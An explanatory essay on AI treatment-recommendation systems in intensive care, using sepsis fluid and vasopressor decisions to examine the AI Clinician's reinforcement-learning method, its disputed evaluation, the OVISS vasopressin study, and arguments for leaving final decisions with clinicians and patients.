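# AI treatment advice in intensive care: the doctor's judgement and the patient's trust

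## Intensive care and the idea of a decision aid

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the part of a hospital for patients whose organs are failing or could fail within hours. Many of them are on ventilators, pumps deliver drugs into their veins at rates that staff adjust day and night, and monitors continuously record heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels. Those records have made intensive care a popular field for machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Most of these programs estimate a risk, such as the chance of death. A smaller group produces treatment recommendations, which name an action, such as giving a certain dose of fluid or of a drug.

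Developers usually present AI programs that recommend treatment as decision aids, whose advice a clinician may accept, change or reject before it affects the patient. This arrangement depends on two things that are harder to ensure in intensive care: a doctor with the time and knowledge to reject bad advice, and patients or families who will accept care from someone who consults software.

### The unit and its patients

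Kildal (2026), a resident doctor in Stockholm, writes in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* that teams make high-stakes decisions under intense time pressure and that clinicians can process only a fraction of the data around them. A physician interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) looks after ten to twelve patients at once and finds it almost impossible to keep track of all the monitor and laboratory data.

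Intensive care doctors make many decisions, most of them minor. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* recorded 17,953 clinical decisions by five ICU doctors over 38 twelve-hour shifts, an average of one every minute and a half. About 90% were classed as small and only eight as large, while another seven concerned the end of a patient's life. Five doctors are a tiny sample, but the proportions fit the work, which consists mostly of adjustments and includes a few major choices.

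Doctors and nurses review each patient together on a daily round. In *Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, a survey of 390 German units, the typical morning round covered 18 beds and lasted an hour, with about 4.3 minutes per patient. Most units held a second round on weekdays with a senior doctor. In most units, pharmacists, who might question a dose, were not regular members of the team.

Many intensive care patients cannot take part in decisions about their treatment, commonly because of sedation, delirium (acute confusion) or encephalopathy (disturbed brain function from illness). A surrogate, usually a relative, then takes part in their place. How often this happens depends on whether one counts decisions or patients. *The Challenges in Using eHealth Decision Resources for Surrogate Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which surrogates took part in up to 71% of medical decisions in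 the first 48 hours. *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* cites a study in which only 17.8% of critically ill patients lacked the capacity to decide. Habit may also widen the gap between these figures. The physicians in the second paper judged nearly half of their patients capable of deciding, yet overwhelmingly took the consent discussion to the family.

### One patient, two treatments

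Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. A hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old woman, has pneumonia and sepsis, along with mild heart failure and a long history of high blood pressure. She weighs 70 kilograms and is sedated on a ventilator. Her mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries across a heartbeat) is 56 millimetres of mercury, below the usual target of 65.

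*Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) describes several faults that combine to lower blood pressure. The blood vessels relax, so more blood pools in the veins and less returns to the heart. The vessels also leak. The heart muscle may pump weakly too, though survivors recover from this in seven to ten days. Fluid given through a drip refills the veins, so more blood returns to the heart. A vasopressor is a drug that narrows blood vessels, and noradrenaline is the standard one. It tightens the veins as well as the arteries, so it has some of the same effect as fluid without adding volume.

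The main international guideline, from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), suggests at least 30 millilitres of salt solution per kilogram in the first three hours, then a vasopressor if the pressure stays low. For this woman, that is 2.1 litres of fluid. Suppose she has had it, but her pressure has reached only 58 and her blood tests still point to tissues short of oxygen. A doctor can give another litre and delay the vasopressor noradrenaline, or start it now and stop the fluid. For patients whose circulation is still inadequate at this stage, the guideline suggests "either a liberal or a restrictive" fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rates the evidence as low certainty.

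Too much fluid does harm. It escapes through the leaking vessels and collects in the lungs and other tissues, so oxygen has further to travel to reach the cells. It also congests the veins of the kidneys, which reduces urine output. McMullan and Silversides point out that clinicians often misread the low output as a need for more fluid. They also describe a trial in adults with septic shock (the severe form of sepsis, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluid) that compared usual care with an aggressive protocol of fluid, vasopressors and transfusions. Patients on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours, compared with 2 litres under usual care, and 48.1% of them died, compared with 33%. Because the protocol combined three treatments, the trial does not show that fluid alone caused the extra deaths.

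Vasopressors can starve tissue of blood, make the heart work harder and disturb its rhythm, according to Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023) in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*. The dose depends partly on how high a blood pressure the doctor wants. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (Aspide and Biasucci, 2026) describes a trial that aimed for 80 to 85 instead of the usual range. Overall survival did not improve and rhythm disturbances rose, but fewer patients with long-standing high blood pressure needed a kidney machine. The woman in the example has a weak heart, which is a reason to give less of the drug, and a history of high blood pressure, which may be a reason to give more.

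Large trials have not settled the matter. Shapiro and colleagues randomly assigned 1,563 patients in 60 American centres to a restrictive fluid strategy with early vasopressors or to a liberal fluid strategy. The restrictive group received about 2.1 litres less fluid over 24 hours. In that group 14.0% died before returning home, compared with 14.9% in the liberal group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, randomised 1,000 patients and again found no difference. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, although fluid on the lungs was more common in the group given more fluid (5.0% against 0.6%). Nearly all the patients in the American trial, and all of those in the later one, entered from emergency departments. An earlier trial inside ICUs,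 which Shapiro and colleagues cite, also found no difference in deaths.

Specialists who commented on the 2026 trial for a McMaster University website disagreed about what it meant. One thought the debate could now be put aside. Another considered the trial too small to detect a relevant difference in deaths, and still leaned towards fluid. In *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, the institute that managed the trial in New Zealand, the emergency physician Peter Jones said that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient.

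The doctor can learn little about this woman from a trial average. Among patients with chronic heart failure in the American trial, the death rate was 3.4 percentage points lower in the restrictive group, but the plausible range ran from 15.3 points lower to 8.5 points higher. Two good doctors can read those numbers, examine her, weigh the risk to her heart against the risk to her kidneys, and order different treatments. Practice does vary. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, an observational study in 70 hospitals, recorded a median of 4.2 litres of fluid by 24 hours, with the middle half of patients receiving between 3.0 and 5.7 litres. When researchers gave clinicians identical written cases for *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, most chose fluid at the start, but a substantial number advised none.

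Some of this variation comes from bad habits rather than reasoned disagreement. McMullan and Silversides cite a study of ICU practice in which half of the patients who had not responded to a first dose of fluid received more. A program that identified the right dose for each patient would therefore be useful both for answering the question that the trials leave open and for checking bad habits.

### Four kinds of system

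Software can enter this decision at different points. The table sorts systems by what they do, using the same patient.

| What the system does | Output for the woman with sepsis | Example | Who takes the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays data | A chart of her pressure, urine and total fluid since admission | Bedside monitor, electronic record | A clinician, who must interpret it |
| Predicts a risk | A high probability that her condition will worsen | Sepsis alarm | A clinician, who chooses whether and how to act |
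| Recommends a treatment | No more fluid; noradrenaline at a stated dose | Dose recommender | A clinician, who accepts, changes or rejects it |
| Acts by itself | A changed setting on a machine attached to her | Automated ventilator | The device, within limits that staff set |

The first three are decision aids. The fourth is a closed-loop system, which measures the patient and adjusts treatment without a clinician approving each change. A clinician can still switch it off or narrow its limits.

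Sepsis alarms count as predictions. Aspide and Biasucci give the example of TREWS, which scans electronic records for early deterioration. Such an alarm doesn't recommend a treatment, but it can put strong pressure on a doctor to give antibiotics, because the guideline recommends them, ideally within an hour, once a doctor recognises probable sepsis. It gives no guidance on choosing between fluid and a vasopressor. The best-known system that does is the AI Clinician, a dose recommender that learned from past patients' records.

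General chatbots such as ChatGPT have no fixed place on the scale. A doctor can ask one to summarise a week of notes (display), to estimate the chance of kidney failure (prediction) or to say whether to start noradrenaline (recommendation), and it will answer all three in the same fluent prose. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, found 30 ICU studies of the language models behind such chatbots. The most common aim was assessing clinical notes, and only two of the models were for recommending treatment.

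Automated ventilators need the least approval from staff, yet they are the kind of system staff know best. In *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, Theilen, Kramer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 510 clinicians, mostly European, between January and July 2023. About 68% had encountered closed-loop (automated) ventilation at least once, and 13% had encountered a decision support system. The respondents counted the ventilators as AI, though such a device can run on fixed rules without machine learning. Automated ventilators may be better known because their task is narrow and the feedback is quick. A ventilator can measure breathing and oxygen soon after each change, whereas it takes weeks to learn whether a patient survived, and even then nobody can tell how one litre of fluid affected the outcome.

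### Autonomy, trust and reliance

Clinician autonomy is a clinician's freedom and practical ability to reach their own judgement and act on it. The practical ability matters as much as the freedom, because a doctor with four minutes per patient may be entitled to overrule a recommendation but not have time to work out whether they should.

Patient autonomy is the patient's right to have care follow their values and choices. A surrogate exercises this right when the patient cannot speak for themselves. The usual model in intensive care is shared decision-making, which *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients* defines as a collaboration between clinicians and patients or surrogates that draws on scientific evidence and the patient's values. Protecting the doctor's autonomy does not automatically protect the patient's. A doctor who overrules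 software out of habit exercises judgement without finding out whether the patient would accept months on a kidney machine.

Trust is an attitude that combines the expectation that a person or tool will serve one well with a willingness to depend on it. Reliance is the act of following the tool's output. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

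Doctors can rely on a decision aid without trusting it, and can trust it without following every recommendation. For example, a program might recommend a dose of noradrenaline for a woman with sepsis. The doctor on duty may think poorly of the program but accept the dose because another patient's heart has just stopped. A colleague who thinks highly of the program might reject the same dose because an ultrasound scan shows that the woman's heart is nearly empty and she needs fluid.

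Such mixed positions were common in the survey by Theilen and colleagues. Of the 510 respondents, 483 were willing to use an AI decision support system and 305 were sceptical because they feared inaccurate results, so at least 278, more than half, gave both answers. Clinicians also differ over what would earn their trust. In interviews by McLennan and colleagues, one physician said they would be comfortable with an unexplained system if evidence showed that it worked, while a nurse thought that a computer, like a member of staff, should be able to explain its decisions.

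Families also place their trust in the doctor. The woman's daughter has watched the doctor at the bedside for three days and trusts her. The daughter does not trust software with her mother's life, and accepts the noradrenaline because she assumes that the doctor has checked the dose. On the night in question the doctor has not checked it, so the daughter is relying on a tool that neither of them trusts.

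Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to detect in a case like this one, because both are defined only for advice that is clearly right or clearly wrong. If the program had recommended another half litre of fluid instead, the trials would not show whether the doctor who refused it had made a mistake.

### How much of this software is in use

Very little AI for intensive care has reached routine use. Berkhout and colleagues reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult intensive care, published between July 2020 and June 2024. Only 25 (2%) had put a model into a clinical setting, and in five of these the staff never saw its output. None of the models had become part of routine practice. Forty-nine models were designed to recommend treatment, and all were still being developed or validated on data. More recently, Kildal wrote that very few promising models reach everyday ICU practice, and in September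 2026 Aspide and Biasucci still placed most ICU models at the development or validation stage. In *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026) expect that predictive models may enter future sepsis guidelines once prospective studies support them, and then as "decision aids rather than replacements for clinical judgment".

The survey seems to contradict this, since 37% of the respondents regularly encountered AI at work. Much of the difference comes from what was counted. Berkhout and colleagues counted published studies, which would not include a ventilator that a hospital had bought, while the respondents named an automated ventilation mode among their most frequent examples. The survey invitation also went to almost 39,000 people, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

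Paper records are one obstacle to using decision aids, however good the models are. Most of the professionals whom McLennan and colleagues interviewed in 24 countries in 2021 and 2022 worked in units that kept records partly or wholly on paper. In some units, a nurse read the numbers off the monitor, wrote them down and typed them into a computer later, so a program meant to advise on how much fluid to give in the next hour would have had no current data to work from.

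## How a treatment recommendation is learned

The AI Clinician, the dose recommender introduced earlier, is useful to study because its developers published the method in detail and other researchers publicly challenged it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a method that learns which sequence of actions earns the highest total reward. Game-playing programs learn this way by trial and error over many games. Experimenting like that on patients with sepsis would be unethical, so the AI Clinician learned only from treatment that doctors had already given.

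### From records to states and doses

The training data came from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The team selected 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis and trained the program on 80% of them. For each patient they took up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step held 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and treatment. If a variable had several readings in one step, the team averaged them, as with heart rate, or added them up, as with urine output.

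No two patients share the same 48 numbers, so the team had to group similar records before they could count how often a treatment had worked. A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour steps into 750 patient states, and discharge and death were two further states. The program then made no distinction between patients in the same state.

The team also simplified treatment. For each four-hour step, they took the total fluid given and the highest vasopressor dose, converting other vasopressors to an equivalent dose of noradrenaline. They divided each treatment into five levels. The first was no treatment, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses doctors had given.

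| Level | Fluid over four hours (millilitres) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

The program could choose from 25 actions, one for each combination of the five levels of each treatment. It recommended the median dose of the level it chose. For the woman with sepsis described earlier, another litre of fluid over the next four hours would be level 5, while starting noradrenaline at 0.1 micrograms would be level 3. The top fluid level has no upper limit, so the program could not distinguish one more litre from three.

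### The value of a dose

The reward is the number that training maximises. For the AI Clinician, it was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if the patient had died. The reward came only at the end of each record, so the algorithm had to estimate how much each earlier dose had contributed to the outcome.

The team counted how often each treatment in each state had led to each other state, and turned the counts into probabilities. As a safety measure, they left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The value of an action then depends on what is likely to happen next:

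Q(s, a) = sum over every next state s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of giving treatment a to a patient in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient will be in state s′ four hours later. R(s′) is any reward for arriving there, and V(s′) is the value of the best treatment available from that point on. The discount factor, 0.99, slightly reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay.

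Suppose, using invented numbers, that in four hours a patient will be stable (a state with a value of 80), worse (a value of −20) or dead (a reward of −100, with no rewards after it). With more fluid, the probabilities of these outcomes are 60%, 35% and 5%. With noradrenaline, they are 70%, 26% and 4%.

- Fluid: 0.60 × 0.99 × 80 + 0.35 × 0.99 × (−20) + 0.05 × (−100) = 35.6
- Noradrenaline: 0.70 × 0.99 × 80 + 0.26 × 0.99 × (−20) + 0.04 × (−100) = 46.3

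The program would recommend noradrenaline.

The values of 80 and −20 depend on later treatment, so the program must calculate all the values together. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each patient state, and the program starts with a random one. It works out the value of every state under that policy, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The final policy lists one treatment for each of the 750 states. At the bedside, the software would find the patient's state and look up the dose.

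The team built 500 versions of the policy from different random selections of the Boston records. They compared the versions by the lower end of the 95% confidence range for estimated performance, kept the best one, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second American database, which covered 128 ICUs. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. The policy's median estimated value was 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The death rate was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones.

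### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

No doctor had treated these patients on the AI Clinician's advice. The figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. Komorowski and colleagues used a form called weighted importance sampling. Each patient gets a weight that depends on how well their actual treatment matched the new policy, and the score is the weighted average of their outcomes.

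The weight for a single step is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it. A match counts for more when doctors rarely made that choice, because the few patients who received the treatment have to represent all those who would receive it under the new policy. Multiplying the weights for all the steps gives the patient's overall weight. If the policy allowed only one action in each state, a patient whose doctors departed from it even once would have an overall weight of zero. The team therefore assumed that the policy would choose the recommended action 99% of the time and that the other actions would share the remaining 1%.

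In an example with invented numbers and no discount, four patients each need two decisions between fluid and noradrenaline. Doctors choose fluid 80% of the time and noradrenaline 20% of the time. The new policy recommends noradrenaline at both steps, giving it a probability of 0.99 and fluid 0.01. The ratio is then 0.99 ÷ 0.20 = 4.95 for a step with noradrenaline and 0.01 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0125 for a step with fluid.

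| Patient | Treatment received | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Noradrenaline, then noradrenaline | 4.95 × 4.95 = 24.5 | Survived (+100) |
| B | Noradrenaline, then fluid | 4.95 × 0.0125 = 0.062 | Died (−100) |
| C | Fluid, then noradrenaline | 0.0125 × 4.95 = 0.062 | Survived (+100) |
| D | Fluid, then fluid | 0.0125 × 0.0125 = 0.0002 | Died (−100) |

Half of the patients survived, so the doctors' treatment scores 0. The new policy's score is the sum of each outcome times its weight, divided by the total weight. This comes to 99.5, which is close to perfect, and almost all of it comes from patient A. If patient A had died of something unrelated to the treatment, the same policy would have scored −99.5.

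Even a large database may contain few patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout, because the number of matches falls with every step. If doctors and the policy agreed half of the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 262,144 would match through all 18 steps of a 72-hour record. The test database held 79,073 admissions.

This problem seems to have affected the published scores. Because of the discount, a survivor with a full 72-hour record contributes about 84 points (100 × 0.99 to the power of 17) instead of 100. On that basis, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 16%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of zero. Shorter records are discounted less, so the AI Clinician's score could allow for some deaths, but even with no discount it would mean that only 8% died.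 Better doses of two treatments seem unlikely to save nearly everyone with sepsis. The heaviest weights probably fell on patients who happened to survive.

One of the team's own checks also suggests that the results are unstable. They kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy 500 times, regrouping the training data each time. The cautious estimate for the AI policy beat the optimistic estimate for the doctors in 66.4% of these runs. The team acknowledges that both the scoring method and the confidence range around it may be biased.

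### How the records mislead

Even a perfect scoring method could not correct for facts missing from the records. Sicker patients receive more drugs, so a drug can look harmful when it helps, a problem statisticians call confounding. In the invented example below, 200 patients are in the same recorded state. Half of them have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that the doctor can see but the database does not contain.

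| | Received a vasopressor | Did not receive one |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Normal skin | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| Everyone in the state | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But a program trained only on the bottom row would learn that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death, and would advise against it.

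The AI Clinician could use 48 variables to tell sicker patients from healthier ones, and it recommended more vasopressor than doctors had given, so confounding did not simply bias it against drugs. Confounding can also make vasopressors look better than they are. Doctors may stop a vasopressor because they expect the patient to die, and the records then make it look as if stopping the drug caused the death. The team therefore excluded patients who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection and whose vasopressors had been stopped by then. That rule would not exclude patients whose doctors never started the drug because the family had asked for comfort care.

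Confounding also weakens the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. A patient who responds well to treatment tends to need ordinary doses, while one who is dying despite treatment may receive extreme ones. The first patient's doses are then closer to the recommended doses, whether or not the recommendations are good.

Another difficulty is that some treatments are rare in the data. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations. The training set had 13,666 admissions with at most 18 steps each, or an average of at most about 13 examples per combination. Doctors mostly choose a few sensible doses in each state, so many combinations have far fewer examples and some have none.

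### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Four months after the AI Clinician appeared, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published a detailed critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that, in the original paper's charts, a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

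In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that when the scoring method evaluates the no-drug policy, it effectively leaves out any patient who received a drug. They argued that the policy scores highly because only the healthiest patients remain. They said the AI policy did not benefit from the same effect, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

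This explains the odd result but also confirms that the method can rank a dangerous policy above doctors by selecting favourable patients. A policy that uses plenty of drugs can score well in the same way if the few patients whose treatment matched it happen to have survived. The implausibly high score of 84.5 suggests that this may have happened.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the AI policy is barely tested on the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no effect on the policy's score if the policy would have recommended a different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that little can be inferred from such a case, whichever treatment was better, and that nothing indicated a bias towards less sick patients. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended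 treatment. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it, so there is little evidence for the advice in those states.

When the critics asked for proof that the model's probabilities fitted the data, the team simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulation predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. That is a good fit, but because the simulation followed the doctors' policy, it doesn't show whether the model is right about treatment that they seldom gave.

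Jeter and colleagues tried to rebuild the system, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model with different data, and that one patient proves nothing. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and thought outside factors probably explained this. If they are right, the case shows how a doctor's decision can make no sense from the record alone.

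The two sides came closest to agreement on the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor starts a vasopressor. The average pressure for that step may look normal, so a program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between available data and the need to follow rapid changes. Later work supports the concern. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, obtained the best and most stable overall performance with steps of one or two hours. In a simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that policies trained on fixed steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times. Standard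 evaluation on past records did not reveal this weakness when the researchers had divided the records into the same fixed steps.

The reply described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and agreed that it needed testing on current patients. Jeter and colleagues had worried about such use, and about press coverage that overstated what the system could do.

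### What the reward leaves out

Jeter and colleagues also wanted to reward the program for meeting short-term goals, such as restoring blood pressure, because doctors use fluid and vasopressors for that purpose. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments that improve such measures have sometimes led to worse survival in trials. They had based the reward on 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients".

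Rewarding the program for 90-day survival involves a value judgement, though survival does matter to most patients. The reward is +100 whether a patient leaves hospital in good health or is alive on day 90 with severe brain damage, so training does not favour the first outcome. The program also receives the full reward for a patient who dies on day 91.

The judgement about how to score each outcome can change the recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment X leads to good recovery in 56% of patients, survival with severe disability in 24% and death in 20%. Treatment Y leads to good recovery in 72%, severe disability in 4% and death in 24%. If death counts as −100 and every survivor counts as +100, X scores 60 and Y scores 52, so the program recommends X. If severe disability counts as 0 instead, X scores 36 and Y scores 48, so the program recommends Y. The two treatments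 tie when severe disability counts as +60.

Patient records cannot establish whether that number should be 0, 60 or 100, because people disagree about what kind of life they would accept. Some patients would take any chance of survival, while others would refuse months of dependence on machines. A program with one fixed reward gives both groups the same advice. Doctors who see the recommended dose but not the reward behind it cannot tell that someone has already made this choice for their patient.

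### Later systems and the start of vasopressin

The weaknesses of the AI Clinician are common in the field. Otten, den Hengst and colleagues (2024), in *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes for critically ill patients?*, searched the literature up to March 2022. They found no study that had shown better patient outcomes, and judged every study to be at high risk of bias.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study known as OVISS, describes a system that had to learn a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. Doctors can add this second vasopressor when noradrenaline does not raise the blood pressure enough. The decision is easier to learn than a choice among 25 dose combinations because each option has more past examples.

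The study used data from 14,453 patients with septic shock at 232 American hospitals. According to the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's summary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from other hospitals.

The resulting policy started vasopressin earlier and in far more patients than doctors did. Jason Lesnick reported in a review for JournalFeed that the model recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The model recommended starting vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. The usual guideline range is 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin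 in Septic Shock*. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Lesnick called the study interesting but not a reason to change his practice.

That effect is large compared with earlier evidence. If 30 of every 100 patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 means about 26 deaths. *ABC's of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, cites pooled results from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs with a relative risk of 0.95, which would mean 28 or 29 deaths. The plausible range for that relative risk includes no benefit. The guide therefore advises caution, but adds that patient selection and timing may explain why the trials found so little benefit. If vasopressin helps mainly when doctors give it early, a trial that started it late would miss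 most of the benefit.

Confounding is the other possible explanation. The researchers compared patients whose doctors happened to agree with the model to patients whose doctors did not. The two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways, such as how soon they noticed shock or how fast they gave antibiotics. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if the records contain them. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study did not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

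A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial uses no AI, but it tests the main idea behind the OVISS policy, that earlier vasopressin saves lives. If fewer patients die with the lower threshold, doctors could adopt it without any software, and researchers would still have to show that using a decision aid to choose the moment for each patient works better than a fixed threshold.

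## Arguments for and against leaving the decision with the doctor

Official guidance on medical AI usually gives clinicians the final say. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) collect several examples in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization also wants clinicians to be able to override an AI system's decisions. Pozzi and colleagues object that such texts let doctors overrule a program but don't explain when they should. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, had asked philosophers to take up the similar question of how much weight doctors should give a machine's advice.

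Whether a good trial of the program could end the doctor's final say depends on why the doctor should have it. A trial could answer the argument that nobody has yet proved the program works, but not the argument that treatment has to fit the patient's values.

### Knowledge of the patient

One argument for keeping the program advisory is about knowledge:

1. A doctor at the bedside has information about the patient that the program lacks.
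2. The program learned from past records, which do not reliably show whether a treatment caused a patient's recovery.
3. A person who combines the advice with the missing information will choose better than the program alone.

The doctor should therefore decide.

Some information, such as mottled skin or a bedside ultrasound scan, may never reach the database. Pozzi and colleagues add the patient's own account to this list. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A program recommends a full course of anti-clotting drugs because similar patients did best on it. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient without them, because she can see that the patient is stable and the patient has told her about bad experiences with these drugs and a fear of bleeding.

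Doctors miss information too, especially when they are busy. Some of what the program lacks could be added to its data. If a nurse recorded mottled skin every hour, a later version could use it. Missing information is therefore a reason to improve the records as well as to leave the decision with the doctor.

The weakness of observational evidence also affects both sides. A doctor's habits come partly from watching earlier patients, but those patients are far fewer than the ones in the database, and the doctor's observations are just as subject to confounding. Current practice does have the advantage that its results are known, whereas nobody knows how many patients would have died if their doctors had followed the AI Clinician.

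The third step is the weakest, because people with extra information do not always use it well. The patient's fear of bleeding is a good reason to discuss which risks they would accept, but it does not make bleeding more likely, and a doctor influenced by it may overestimate the danger. Only experiments can show whether doctors advised by a program choose better than the program alone. Until someone runs them, the argument from knowledge gives only provisional support for keeping the program advisory.

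### What the patient would accept

Even a program that predicted every outcome perfectly could recommend the wrong treatment if it used the same reward for every patient, because patients differ in which outcomes they would accept. The choice should therefore belong to someone who can find out what the particular patient wants.

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) develops this argument using Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. But one patient with terminal cancer may want more chemotherapy, while another wants only comfort. McDougall thinks the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and that it is too late to discuss them once the doctor has seen the list. She also worries that doctors and patients will treat the ranking as the correct answer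 and overlook the value judgement behind it.

She proposes "value-flexible" programs, which adapt their ranking to the individual patient. Of the two invented treatments in the discussion of rewards, X kept slightly more patients alive, but Y left far fewer severely disabled. A value-flexible program could display the figures for both, with a note that X suits someone who would find life with severe disability nearly as good as full recovery, while Y suits someone who would find it much worse. The daughter of the woman with sepsis could then judge which description fits her mother. The program would need to predict disability, which the AI Clinician cannot do because its developers trained it on survival alone.

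The argument from values is therefore a stronger reason to protect the patient's role in the decision than the doctor's. Doctors can also impose their own values or fail to ask about the patient's. A program that prompted a discussion of the patient's values might support the patient's autonomy better than a doctor who never raised them.

The argument also applies to some decisions more than others. Nobody needs to consult the daughter about slightly raising the dose of noradrenaline to maintain an agreed blood pressure. Her mother's values matter most in the few decisions that trade a chance of survival against disability or months of dependence on machines.

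### Whether more treatment is the right aim

For some patients, the first question is whether to continue intensive treatment at all. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, argue that AI research on sepsis has neglected this question. Two of the five authors, Komorowski and Celi, also helped develop the AI Clinician and had earlier defended using 90-day survival as its reward.

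The title refers to Ivan Illich, an Austrian social critic. In *Medical Nemesis* (1976), he argued that modern medicine had turned death from a natural, communal experience into a failure of treatment, and that this led to aggressive care that prolonged suffering. Komorowski and colleagues apply his argument to sepsis, which doctors and developers nearly always treat as an acute illness that the right care can reverse. In a patient who is frail or has advanced disease, sepsis may instead be the way life ends. Choosing a better dose will not help such a patient if the aim should have been comfort.

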